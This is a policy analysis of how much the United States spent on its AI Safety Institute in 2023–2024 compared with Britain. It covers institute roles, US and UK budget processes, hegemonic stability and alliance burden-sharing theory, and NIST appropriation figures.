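# What the United States spent on international AI safety leadership, 2023–2024

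## The institutes, the joint work and how their budgets are set

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, a day apart, and over the following year American officials presented their country as the leader of international work on AI safety. But the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) started with up to $10 million, while the British government had put £100 million into the taskforce that became its own institute (UK AISI). The significance of that gap depends on what the institutes do and how their budgets are set under two very different systems.

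### What an institute does

By October 2024, seven jurisdictions had an AI safety institute or a similar body. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the British, American and Japanese institutes together as technical government bodies that focus on the safety of advanced AI and have no regulatory powers.

The institutes' main job is testing, in which staff give a model tasks and observe what it can do. The UK AISI's published tests of 2024 covered whether models could help with cyberattacks, whether they offered expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology that someone could misuse, whether they could carry out long sequences of actions on their own, and whether users could get round their safeguards. Institutes also do research, such as a British project on "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a particular system is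 safe in a particular setting. They write guidance too. In July 2024 the US AISI published draft guidance on misuse, with advice to developers on setting risk thresholds and protecting models from theft.

The institutes' work does not amount to licensing. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) ruled out certifying any system as safe and left release decisions to others. The institute would depend on companies agreeing to give it access.

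The two founding institutes started with different jobs. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from a Washington think tank, described the American one as mainly a policy body that would turn an existing federal framework for managing AI risk into practical tests and guidance. The British one was to work at the research frontier and publish its findings for "friends and competitors alike". By May 2024 the US AISI was also planning to test models before their release, so the two roles became more similar, at least as planned.

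One country's findings can help others because the models are the same everywhere. If a model released in California will help a user make a weapon, it will do so in Tokyo or Ottawa too, and a government that learns this from someone else's test need not pay to repeat it. The UK government planned to share results with other countries where companies would deploy advanced models. Japan planned to rely on such sharing. According to Araujo and colleagues, its institute had said it would do no research and development of its own and would use evaluations done elsewhere. They thought Canada and the EU might end up in a similar position, given their resources and their access to the leading companies. Tools are even easier to share than results, and the UK AISI released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use.

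Some of the most important tests concern weapons and national security and draw on sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. Britain's promise to share applied only where sharing was safe and appropriate, so an ally may get the general conclusion without the details.

### From taskforce to network

- April 2023: the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September.
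- 1–2 November 2023: the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. On the first day Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AISI in a speech at the American embassy in London. It would sit inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Commerce Department. A day later the British government turned its taskforce into the UK AISI.
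- February 2024: Japan set up its institute.
- May 2024: at a second summit, in Seoul, governments agreed to link their institutes in an international network.
- November 2024: the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met for the first time, in San Francisco, with the US government as host.
- February 2025: the UK AISI became the AI Security Institute.
- June 2025: the US AISI became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within NIST, as NIST (2025) told its advisers.
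- December 2025: the network took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the British institute as coordinator.

The American body has since changed its name again. Its current name, given in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". The name was in use by 12 October 2026, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials.

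The centre's work changed along with its name. It still tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but NIST now also asks it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Its 2026 budget therefore pays for somewhat different work than its 2024 budget did.

### How Washington sets a budget

The American institute gets its money through NIST, which gets most of its own from Congress. The Constitution allows no spending from the Treasury without an appropriation, a law that lets an agency spend a stated sum, usually for one fiscal year. The US fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named after the year in which it ends. A president can ask for money and sign or veto the resulting bill, but cannot set the amount.

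*NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2025) describes how the agency plans its budget more than a year ahead. In June 2025, NIST was about to start planning for the year beginning in October 2026. NIST sends a proposal to the Commerce Department, which passes its version to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office. That office sends back allocations, and the president then submits a request to Congress, due by law on the first Monday in February. An idea can be dropped at any of these stages without the public hearing of it.

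Harris announced the US AISI in a speech on 1 November 2023, a month into fiscal year 2024 and months after the regular budget request for that year had gone to Congress. The first regular request that could include a line for the institute was the one for fiscal year 2025, which began eleven months after the announcement. Until then, the institute needed money from another source.

Once the request arrives, the House and the Senate each work on it separately. Saturno and Lynch (2023), in *The Appropriations Process*, a guide from Congress's own research service, describe the stages:

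1. Each chamber's appropriations committee has twelve subcommittees, and the one for Commerce, Justice and Science handles NIST. It studies the request, usually holds hearings with agency officials, and drafts a bill.
2. The full committee amends the draft and votes on it. A written report goes with the bill and explains how the committee wants agencies to use the money.
3. Each chamber debates and votes. In the Senate it can take 60 votes out of 100 just to end the debate.
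4. The two chambers settle their differences, since both must pass an identical text, and the president signs or vetoes it.

A subcommittee can leave a request out of its draft, or one chamber can include it and then drop it in negotiations with the other. A sum in a House or Senate bill is therefore only a proposal and may never be funded.

A budget request can also fail because Congress doesn't pass a new spending bill. Between fiscal year 1977 and the time Saturno and Lynch were writing, Congress had passed all its regular spending bills on time in only four years, most recently for fiscal year 1997. When Congress is late, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that extends earlier funding levels. Most of these laws bar agencies from starting new programmes. Congress can write in exceptions, known as "anomalies", but a programme needs someone to push for one. Some continuing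 resolutions last the whole year, as in fiscal year 2025. Even though no member of Congress has to vote against AI safety, a full-year continuing resolution has much the same effect as a refusal for a young institute whose plans depend on a request for more money.

An appropriation typically gives a lump sum to a broad account; NIST's laboratory account received $857.2 million in fiscal year 2025. The agency then drafts a spending plan to divide the money, the Commerce Department and the White House budget office review it, and Congress approves it before the funds arrive. More than eight months into that fiscal year, Szakal could give only an estimated date for Congress's approval. Agencies have some room to move money between purposes later, which is called reprogramming. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Appropriations 101* (2026) notes that they must first notify the appropriations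 committees, and in some cases get their consent.

An authorization is a different kind of law from an appropriation, though news reports often confuse the two. It creates or continues a programme and may name a sum for it, but for a programme of this type it provides no money. In an example from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a law creates a food inspection programme and sets a funding limit for five years, but the programme gets nothing until an appropriation also becomes law. Congress may appropriate less than the authorized sum, or nothing. It can also fund something it never authorized, because the rule against this is an internal rule of the two chambers and they can set it aside.

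(There is a large exception. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process* points out that well over half of federal spending flows directly from authorizing laws, mostly for benefit programmes. NIST's laboratory work is outside that category and depends on appropriations.)

A bill to establish an AI safety institute would therefore have given the US AISI a firmer legal basis but no funding, even if the bill named a dollar amount.

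### How London does it

In Britain the government asks for money and the House of Commons grants it, an old constitutional rule set out in HM Treasury's *HMT Main Estimates*. Only the government may ask, and other MPs can propose cuts but not increases. The spending plans usually pass without a recorded vote, according to *Government spending*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. In 2016–17 the Commons approved £638.6 billion over three days of debate. A government with a majority can expect to get what it asks for, and it doesn't have to bargain with a second chamber over a rival bill.

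British ministers can also plan further ahead. In a spending review, the Treasury sets limits for each department for up to five years, and Parliament does not vote on them. The UK AISI began with a multi-year promise in November 2023, when the government said it would keep the taskforce's annual funding at its 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade.

The later years of such a promise have no legal force when ministers announce them, because Parliament approves money for one year at a time (the British financial year runs from April to March). Fox (2025), in *What role does Parliament play in the Spending Review?*, warns that economic shocks and political pressure can lead to significant revisions. The promise to the UK AISI also depended on the institute continuing to show that it needed that much public money, and the government that made the promise left office in July 2024. Even so,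 a British institute can hire and sign contracts based on a ministerial plan in a way that an American one cannot, because the ministers who make the plan normally control the votes that fund it.

The British figure reflects fairly directly what ministers chose to spend. The American figure depends on what the White House asked for, what Congress allowed, and what NIST could spare, so a low figure does not by itself show that the administration wanted to spend little.

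### Comparing the figures

Comparing £100 million with $10 million is misleading because the first is a multi-year sum and the second is annual. Araujo and colleagues list "£100 million until 2030" for Britain and "$10 million for 2024/2025" for the United States. Spread over the seven British financial years from 2023–24 to 2029–30, £100 million is about £14 million a year, less than twice the American figure at the exchange rates of the time. But the UK government called the £100 million an "initial" investment in the taskforce and promised the annual funding separately. On that account, the yearly gap is much wider than two to one. Comparing annual budgets is safer, and the Associated Press did so in November 2026. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), the agency put the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth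 of its British counterpart's annual budget. That ratio is for 2026 and cannot be assumed to hold for 2024.

Money moved from other work is weaker evidence than new money of what a country was willing to pay for leadership, though the test results it funds are just as useful to an ally. In fiscal year 2025 NIST planned to spend $10.0 million on AI out of its existing laboratory funds. Szakal showed that account flat at $857.2 million for the second year running. Congress had added nothing, so the money came at the expense of other work at the agency. The British sum is not clearly new either. It came out of a research and development budget that the government was raising to £20 billion, and ministers could have spent that increase on something else.

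NIST's overall total is an even worse guide. It fell from $1,460.0 million in fiscal year 2024 to $1,157.0 million in 2025. The entire $303 million drop was in money for outside projects that members of Congress had picked, not in funding for the agency's science.

Labels can also mislead, because "AI" money is often not safety money. The British taskforce had three tasks when it received its £100 million: safety research, finding uses for AI in public services, and strengthening the country's AI capabilities. Only the safety work passed to the UK AISI in November 2023, and the other two tasks stayed in the ministry, so counting the full £100 million as safety spending may overstate the British effort. The institute also got priority access to a national computing programme whose cost is not included in the £100 million, so leaving out computing power understates the effort.

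American figures are also hard to compare. NIST's $10.0 million for AI in fiscal year 2025 covered research, testing methods, technical guidance and standards across the agency. NIST had planned model evaluations outside the US AISI, in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI. The EU's AI Office, which Araujo and colleagues list with €46.5 million in set-up funding, is even harder to compare because it enforces the EU's AI law as well as testing models.

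## What the theory expects a leading state to pay

Whether $10 million was small for a country that claimed to lead depends on what leading countries normally pay. The best-known answer comes from hegemonic stability theory, which holds that international order is most likely when one dominant state, the hegemon, supplies or enforces it. American scholars developed the theory in the 1970s to explain trade and money, and had mostly stopped arguing about it by the mid-1990s, as Cohen recounts in *A Really Big Question* (2008). The theory has a benevolent version, in which the leader pays, and a coercive one, in which the leader can make others pay.

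### Kindleberger's stabilizer

The economist Charles Kindleberger made the argument in *The World in Depression* (1973), a history of the slump of the 1930s. He wanted to know why it was so deep and lasted so long. His answer was that Britain, which had steadied the world economy until 1913, could no longer afford to, while the United States could afford to and wouldn't. Eichengreen and DeLong, in *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939* (2012), quote his list of what a leading country should have provided:

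- a fairly open market for "distress goods", which producers in trouble could not sell elsewhere
- long-term lending abroad that rose when times were bad
- "discounting in crisis", which means lending against banks' short-term assets when nobody else will

These services can be expensive, and the world needs them most in a slump, when the leader's own budget is under strain. Kindleberger treated stability as a public good because nobody can exclude a country that doesn't help, and one country's benefit leaves no less for the rest. Such goods encourage free riding, in which countries take the benefit and leave the cost to others.

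According to the reasoning in Webb and Krasner's *Hegemonic stability theory* (1989), a small country knows that its own contribution will hardly affect whether the world economy is stable, so it looks after its own interests and hopes that others will provide stability. If every country is small or medium-sized, they all reason this way and the world gets too little stability. Only a dominant country has both the means and the motive to provide it alone.

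Kindleberger wrote, in a passage that Cohen quotes, that a leader must be prepared to take on "an undue share of the burdens of the system". On this view, a leader must pay more than its proportional share. Being the largest contributor isn't enough, since the largest economy would be that even if every country paid in proportion to the size of its economy.

Kindleberger also thought that order might outlast a leader. According to Gilpin's *The Political Economy of International Relations* (1987), Kindleberger wrote in a 1981 article on dominance and leadership that a new leader, a set of rules binding on everyone, or continuous coordination among the main powers could restore stability once a leader had weakened. In his 1973 book, he had already called international institutions with real authority the most attractive outcome, and perhaps the least likely.

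Kindleberger was explaining one historical episode. Other scholars turned his account into a theory and applied it to virtually every setting in which nations interact, as Eichengreen (1996) complains in *Hegemonic Stability Theory and Economic Analysis*. Kindleberger seems to have had misgivings too. In *On Kindleberger and hegemony*, Meardon (2014) describes an essay Kindleberger co-wrote in the 1990s as an effort to reclaim the theory from the people who had developed it. Applying the theory to AI testing stretches it further, and the three services on Kindleberger's list carry over only by analogy.

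### The coercive version

The political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner accepted Kindleberger's logic but doubted that leaders act out of public spirit. In their version, a dominant state wants open trade because it makes the state richer and more powerful. It can, in Krasner's phrase, "entice or compel" other states to go along. Cohen notes that it can also threaten to cut off trade or investment unless they share the cost of public goods.

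Webb and Krasner point out that the leader has much the same jobs in both versions: it organizes trade talks, manages the international currency and supplies capital. The versions differ in the leader's motives and in what it can demand in return. A self-interested leader may still give up a good deal. During the Cold War, for the sake of its own security, the United States tolerated West European and Japanese departures from free trade to keep those countries on its side.

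The coercive version also allows for rivalry. Kindleberger assumed that every country gains from a stable system and that the only difficulty is getting someone to provide it. Gilpin and Krasner held that a powerful state may reject an arrangement that benefits everyone if a rival would gain more and become a threat. A government that thinks this way about AI might pay generously for tests but share little of what it learns.

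Gilpin did not expect any leader to keep paying forever. Military costs and consumption at home grow faster than savings and investment, competitors catch up, and the leader "grows weary and frustrated with the free riders". The arrangements it set up can outlive its dominance because they are easier to maintain than to create, but Gilpin quotes a later remark of Kindleberger's that they tend to decay without fresh attention and money.

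### Why large allies pay more than their share

Neither version offers a way to work out how much a leader will pay, but an older economics paper does. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) asked why NATO's smaller members devoted smaller shares of their incomes to defence than the larger ones did, although the European members were much nearer the front line than the United States. They showed that national self-interest was enough to explain the difference, which some people had attributed to American virtue or other countries' irresponsibility.

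Their argument works for any public good that a few states supply. Suppose each unit of the good costs 1 and the states together provide G units. Each state gains v·ln(G), where v measures how much it values the good. One more unit is then worth v/G to that state, which falls as G grows. A state acting for itself keeps paying as long as v/G is above 1, so on its own it would stop at G = v.

State A has v = 80 and state B has v = 10. Alone, A would buy 80 units and B would buy 10. Once they are allies, each benefits from what the other buys. If A buys 80 units, one more would cost B 1 and be worth only 10/80, or 0.125, to it, so B buys nothing. A still buys 80 because nobody else is paying. An agreement that A buys 70 and B buys 10 would not hold. B would save 1 on each unit it dropped and lose only about an eighth of that in benefit, so it would drop all ten, and A would make up the difference.

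A therefore pays the whole cost and gets eight-ninths of the benefit. The total is also too low. An extra unit is worth (80 + 10)/G to the two states together, so their best joint total is 90 units. Neither will buy the last ten, because each compares the full price of a unit with only its own share of the benefit.

In this case the shortfall does little harm. The two states' combined gain, after costs, is 314.4 with 80 units and 315.0 with 90. But suppose nine states each have v = 10, so that their valuations still add up to 90. None of them will pay for anything beyond the tenth unit, and the combined gain falls to 197.2. The exact numbers depend on the logarithm, but other curves that flatten out in the same way would produce a similar pattern. This illustrates Kindleberger's case for a leader, since states gain much more from a public good when one of them values it enough to pay for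 it alone.

The example does not include income. If B's economy were ten times the size of A's, A would still pay for everything, because A has v = 80. Olson and Zeckhauser call the member that puts the higher absolute value on the good "larger." If two allies have equal incomes, the one more worried about the common enemy will pay more than its share of the benefits. Olson and Zeckhauser expect big economies to value the good more when other things are equal, but allies often differ in other ways.

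Income matters once a country has to give up other things to pay, which makes the result less extreme. Olson and Zeckhauser imagine Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which have the same tastes and income per head, but Big Atlantis has twice the people. Suppose it also pays twice as much for defence, which looks fair. An extra unit of defence costs both countries the same but is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis, because it protects twice as many people there. So either Big Atlantis will want to buy more or Little Atlantis will want to buy less, and the burden shifts towards the big country.

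The NATO figures for 1964 fitted this fairly well. Across 14 members, the rank correlation between the size of a country's economy and the share of it spent on defence was 0.49, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product and Luxembourg 1.7%. Portugal was the exception, with the second-smallest economy but spending of 7.7%, partly because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. Spending on that war benefited only Portugal, and Olson and Zeckhauser expected such private benefits to make burdens more even.

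They found a similar pattern at the United Nations, where larger countries were better at paying their assessed contributions. The evidence on foreign aid was mixed. One set of figures showed a strong correlation between national income and the share of it spent on aid, while another showed a weaker correlation that was not significant at the usual level. Private benefits probably influenced aid too, since donors tended to favour places where they had a special interest, such as their colonies.

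The pattern changes when allies share each extra cost by a formula. NATO paid for common pipelines and supply depots this way. Each member covered a negotiated percentage of whatever the alliance built, so a small country could not leave the bill to others. By Olson and Zeckhauser's figures for 1960, the United States had about 63% of the members' combined national income and accounted for 74% of their military budgets, but it paid only 37% of the bill for pipelines and depots. Smaller members had another reason to pay, since the depots were in continental Europe and eventually belonged to the host countries. A national AI safety institute resembles a military budget because each government decides alone what to spend, while a joint fund with fixed shares would be more like the pipelines.

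Olson and Zeckhauser also doubted that a leader could persuade its allies to pay more, which is a problem for the coercive version of the theory. The leader values the alliance most, so it would lose most by carrying out a threat to stop contributing. It also has less to gain, because a small ally that gives in adds only a small sum. The leader in Gilpin and Krasner's account has other ways to press its allies, such as restricting access to its market, and needn't threaten the public good itself.

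### Small groups without a hegemon

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, objected that both versions must assume that the issue at stake is a public good and that states cannot act together to provide it. He thought the second assumption would often fail.

The earlier example shows why if we replace A and B with two equal states, each with v = 45, so that the valuations still add up to 90. If each state acts only in its own interest, they provide a total of 45 units, compared with the 80 that A provided. If they instead agree that each will pay 45 as long as the other does, they provide 90 units, which is the joint optimum. Each then gains 157.5, compared with 148.8 if they split a total of 45 evenly without a deal.

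A state that stops contributing while its partner still pays 45 gains 171.3 in that round, 13.8 more than if it had kept the deal. If its partner then gives up on the deal, both fall back to 148.8 a round, 8.7 less than under the deal. By the second of those rounds, the state that cheated is worse off overall than if it had kept contributing. Governments set budgets every year, so a deal like this has a fair chance of lasting if each can see what the other spends.

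| States and how they act | Units provided | Who pays | Combined gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 80 and v = 10, separately | 80 | The state with v = 80 | 314.4 |
| Nine states with v = 10, separately | 10 | Any split | 197.2 |
| Two states with v = 45, separately | 45 | Any split | 297.6 |
| Two states with v = 45, with a deal | 90 | 45 each | 315.0 |

Under the deal between equals, the states produce slightly more than the hegemon did and divide the cost evenly. Snidal therefore argued that the decline of a hegemon could leave states better off, and that hegemonic stability was only a special case of cooperation.

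Robert Keohane, who gave the theory its name and disagreed with it, had made a related argument in *After Hegemony* (1984). As Cohen summarizes it, the logic of public goods does not limit leadership to one country. A core of two or more can lead if they cooperate, provided the core is small enough for each member's contribution to depend on the others'. Keohane also thought that international institutions could help sustain cooperation after a hegemon's decline, because their norms discourage the behaviour they forbid. Hausken and Plümper later modelled how several leaders can supply a public good jointly, and when a free rider does better by starting to contribute, in *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers* (1997).

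A large state might also lead without paying most of the cost. *The demand for international regimes* (Keohane, 1982) observes that a state that is large relative to the group has more reason than a small one both to provide such goods itself and to organize their provision. Organizing can be much cheaper than providing. Getting ten governments to meet and agree on a testing method costs very little compared with running the tests.

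In *Leading Questions*, Pahre tested several formal models against periods between 1815 and 1967 and found that leaders were less likely than other states to take part in international cooperation. The presence of a leader made followers more likely to cooperate among themselves, which could in turn prompt the leader to join them.

The historical evidence for the theory is mixed. According to Cohen, Krasner's own account explained only half of the six periods of trade he examined between 1820 and the 1970s. Eichengreen found evidence both for and against the theory in his study of monetary systems. Gilpin admitted that nobody could prove or disprove it with only two hegemonic systems to study, the British and the American. These are good reasons to use the theory as a source of expectations about who pays, not as a law that could predict what Washington would do.

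### Goods that a leader can withhold

Snidal's other assumption, that the issue is a public good, is just as open to doubt. Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, lists it among three parts of the theory that critics had attacked, though she thought the critics overstated their case. Free trade is the standard example. A country can close its market to one partner and leave it open to another, so a state that wants access cannot count on a free ride and may have to give something in return.

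AI testing produces goods of both kinds. Britain's Inspect software is open even to countries that paid nothing towards it. But a government that learns how a model might help someone build a weapon can choose which allies to tell, and could ask them for money, staff or data in exchange. Olson and Zeckhauser's argument fits the software much better than it fits this kind of finding, which is better explained by the coercive version.

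In a 1993 review that, in Cohen's view, more or less ended the debate, David Lake also distinguished "leadership theory", which is about who supplies the shared services that keep the international economy stable, from "hegemony theory", which is about which countries want open trade and why. Paying for model tests that other countries can use is leadership in Lake's sense. Defending American companies against foreign regulation, which NIST now lists among the US centre's tasks, is closer to hegemony, so money spent on it would be weak evidence that the United States was paying for a common good.

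### The theory in writing on AI governance

*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 research agenda, found that existing work was mainly descriptive and had largely failed to explain why governance took the form it did. It recommended power-based theories as a promising way to study how competition between great powers shapes regulation, but did not propose a test of who pays.

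*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that the United States and China cannot credibly verify each other's AI systems, which gives technically capable middle powers a chance to mediate and certify. If that is right, a middle power that pays for a good testing institute gets influence as well as safety. That influence is a private benefit, like Portugal's in Angola, and would lead such countries to spend more than the simple model suggests. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines how AI has changed cooperation among states and notes that only a few states take part continuously in the most significant joint efforts. Snidal expected cooperation without a hegemon to be possible in a small group of active states like this.

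### Four predictions

Kindleberger argued that the system broke down because the strongest country did not pay in 1929. Low American spending would therefore be consistent with his theory, and would mean that the United States was not acting as a leader in his sense, whatever its officials said. Olson and Zeckhauser do predict who will pay, but their prediction applies only to a country that values the good highly, and nobody can observe that value directly. Inferring it from spending would be circular, because the biggest spender would always be the country that cared most. The predictions below therefore use the size of a country's economy as a rough guide to how much it values the good, as Olson and Zeckhauser did in their tests.

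1. The leader pays the most in absolute terms. This is the easiest test for the United States to pass, since it has by far the larger economy of the two founding countries and would come first even if both paid in proportion. A smaller country spending more on comparable work in the same year would count against the prediction, and would count heavily. Staff and computing power are payments too, so a gap in cash alone would not be decisive.

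2. The leader pays more than its share of the group's combined GDP. This is the "undue share" in Kindleberger's phrase, and the United States met the standard in NATO's military budgets in 1960. An American share of total spending at or below the American share of GDP would count against it. The choice of group can tilt the result, because each added country that spends nothing lowers the leader's share of GDP without changing its share of the spending. Costs that governments divide by a fixed formula should stay out of the sum, as Olson and Zeckhauser would not expect the leader to overpay there.

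3. The leader pays early and steadily, and keeps paying when others do not. This comes from Kindleberger's list, where the leader lends more in bad times and steps in during a crisis, and from his remark about upkeep. The nearest equivalents in AI safety are being among the first to fund a testing body, giving it money it can count on for several years, and filling the gap when another government cuts back. It would count against the prediction if another country paid first and committed itself for longer, or if American funding depended each year on what an agency could spare. If no other government cut back in the period, the last part of the prediction has no test.

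4. In the coercive version, the leader gets others to pay. High spending by allies is not enough to confirm this, since they may have had their own reasons. There has to be some sign that Washington asked them to contribute, and that it offered something in return or threatened to withhold it, before they raised their spending. Allies who set their budgets before any American request, or who ignored one, would count against it. Without this condition no set of figures could ever embarrass the theory: a leader that paid a lot would fit Kindleberger's version, and a leader that paid little while its allies paid more would fit Gilpin's.

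## The first American money: $10 million moved within NIST and $10 million from a technology fund

The US AISI had no appropriation of its own when Vice President Harris announced it in November 2023. Its job was to help the Commerce Department carry out the duties that President Biden had just assigned in Executive Order 14110 on AI. Three months later, when the administration named the institute's first director, VentureBeat reported that officials had disclosed little about where the funding would come from. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told the outlet that the institute was "an unfunded mandate".

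Chowdhury was right at the time, because Congress had not yet passed the year's spending bills and stopgap laws held NIST to the previous year's funding level. The institute's consortium of companies and research groups charged $1,000 a year for membership, so 200 members would bring in only about $200,000. NIST was making plans anyway. In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties criticised the agency for failing to announce a competition for research grants connected with the institute.

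On 5 January 2024, four senators asked for money. Todd Young and Mike Rounds, both Republicans, and Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell, both Democrats, wrote to the leaders of the Senate subcommittee that handles NIST's budget. In their letter, which the Office of Senator Todd Young (2024) published, they requested $10 million for fiscal year 2024 and described the institute as a "cost-effective" way for the United States to keep its lead in AI and show that it wanted to work with other countries. They understood that NIST would use the money to:

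- hire experts in measuring what models can do and in red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses
- help set up a joint research centre on testing methods and safety
- support the consortium

The request was modest. The previous April, before the institute existed, the AI company Anthropic had called for $15 million to fund NIST's AI measurement and standards work.

### Ten million dollars from NIST's own laboratories

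Biden signed the spending law for fiscal year 2024 on 9 March, more than five months into the fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2024 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. Congress allowed NIST "up to" $10 million for the institute but set no minimum. MeriTalk's *Commerce, NIST seeing haircuts in FY2024 spending bill* described the sum as also covering NIST's duties under the executive order, so the institute may not have been entitled to all of it.

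The institute got permission to spend $10 million, but Congress did not add the money to NIST's budget. Szakal, presenting the budget to NIST's advisers in June 2024, labelled it a "reprogramming" of NIST's base research funding, to be taken from the $857.2 million that Congress had provided for laboratory programmes. This is why members of Congress could describe the same event differently. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, the four senators welcomed $10 million in "initial funding". Representative Haley Stevens, a Democrat who had asked for an additional $10 million with the Republican Jay Obernolte, told reporters that Congress hadn't granted it.

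The $10 million was about 1.2% of NIST's laboratory budget and 0.7% of its total budget. Laboratory programmes were already receiving $33.3 million (3.7%) less than the $890.5 million they had received the year before. If NIST moved the full $10 million, it had $847.2 million left for all its other laboratory work, $43.3 million (4.9%) less than in 2023. The loss was somewhat smaller if the institute took over work that NIST was already doing, as the senators expected it to in part.

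NIST also had limited choice about where to cut. Following instructions from Congress, it planned to hold sixteen areas, including cybersecurity, quantum science, forensics and its measurement services, at their 2023 funding levels, so the savings had to come from its other work.

A Democratic staff member on the House Science Committee made the same point in *NSF, NIST appropriations cuts met with disappointment as Biden seeks increases*, an article in FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology. The staffer said that the institute could lead to cuts in other research, and that Congress had never before cut the account's programme funding. A Senate Republican aide replied that the account had risen sharply in 2023 and was still above its 2022 level. The appropriations summary from NIST (2024) supports the aide's claim. Excluding local projects, the account held $812.4 million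 in 2022, and the 2024 figure was 5.5% higher, before adjusting for inflation.

Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, presented the money as a victory. In Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*, his office called it a "down payment" on carrying out the executive order. The phrase is partly fair because Biden's request for fiscal year 2025 asked for more, but NIST used money it already had. Chowdhury's complaint also no longer fully applied after March 2024, because NIST now had clear legal authority to pay for the institute, although it had to take the money from other research.

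### How far NIST's budget fell

NIST's total budget fell 10.3%, from $1,627.3 million to $1,460.0 million, though FedScoop and others reported a fall of "nearly 12%". The difference is probably due to a one-off supplement that NIST received in fiscal year 2023, which NIST's own summary leaves out entirely. In June 2023, Szakal listed the supplement as $67 million: $40 million for investigations after storms and $27 million for manufacturing programmes. Adding only the manufacturing money gives a 2023 total of $1,654.3 million and a fall of 11.7%. Adding all $67 million would give a fall of 13.8%, which is too large to match the reported figure.

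Other reports support this. MeriTalk put the 2023 budget at $1.65 billion. The Federation of American Scientists' *FY 2024 CHIPS and Science Appropriations Update* (2023) put it $103 million above the target Congress had authorized in the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that set funding targets for science agencies. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) gave that target as $1.55 billion, which also implies a budget of about $1.65 billion. By 4 March 2024, Divyansh Kaushik, who worked at the Federation, had used the figure "nearly 12%" in Axios' *Congress misses the mark on science and tech funding* (2024).

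Ambrose (2024), in *Many Science Agencies Cut in Final FY24 Budget*, reported that NIST's base budget, excluding projects outside the agency, was down 8%. An 8% drop matches the budget only if the 2023 figure includes the $27 million supplement.

| NIST budget, in millions of dollars | FY2023 | FY2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, regular appropriations | 1,627.3 | 1,460.0 | −10.3% |
| Total, with the 2023 manufacturing supplement | 1,654.3 | 1,460.0 | −11.7% |
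| Total without local projects | 1,232.5 | 1,157.0 | −6.1% |
| Total without local projects, with the supplement | 1,259.5 | 1,157.0 | −8.1% |
| Laboratory programmes | 890.5 | 857.2 | −3.7% |
| Laboratory programmes, less $10 million for the institute | 890.5 | 847.2 | −4.9% |

(NIST's appropriations summary uses "laboratory programs" for a narrower line, which fell from $763.3 million to $743.5 million. The table follows Szakal's broader use.)

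The laboratory rows show the budget that the institute's money came from. The totals also include earmarks, money for outside projects that members of Congress pick for their own states and districts. Earmarks made up $303.0 million of NIST's 2024 budget, over a fifth of the total. They paid for things like university science equipment and outside research centres, according to Axios' *Congress stuffs NIST's budget with hundreds of millions in earmarks* (2024). NIST passes this money on and can't use it to test AI models.

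Earmarks had been even larger in 2023, at $394.8 million. The drop in these local projects accounted for $91.8 million of the $167.3 million fall in NIST's total. Another $42.2 million came out of NIST's own buildings budget and $33.3 million out of laboratory programmes. The percentage cut to NIST's science was therefore about a third of the 12% figure.

Earmarks also moved between accounts, which could mislead people in the opposite direction. The research account gained $127.0 million despite a cut to the laboratories, because its earmarks rose by $160.3 million, from $62.5 million to $222.8 million. Construction lost $294.3 million. Jason Rittenberg, writing for the innovation policy group SSTI, attributed the overall fall "entirely" to construction, which fits the account totals but misses the cut to the laboratories.

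This had little to do with AI. In June 2023, as part of a deal to raise the government's debt limit, Congress had capped non-defence spending for the following year at close to its existing level. Other science agencies lost money too, and the National Science Foundation's budget fell by about 8%. The new institute was competing with established programmes for a fixed sum, so even a mention in the spending law showed some support.

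Building repairs also competed for NIST's money. In February 2023 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, reported that the state of NIST's facilities was preventing the agency from achieving its mission. According to Szakal's summary, the effects included frequent power cuts, flood damage to equipment worth millions of dollars, and productivity losses of 10% to 40%. By June 2024 NIST put its repair backlog at over $1 billion. Congress had just cut the agency's buildings budget by about a third, to $87.8 million. Recurring annual costs took $54.6 million of that, leaving $33.2 million, or about 3% of the backlog.

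### A second $10 million, mostly or partly on loan

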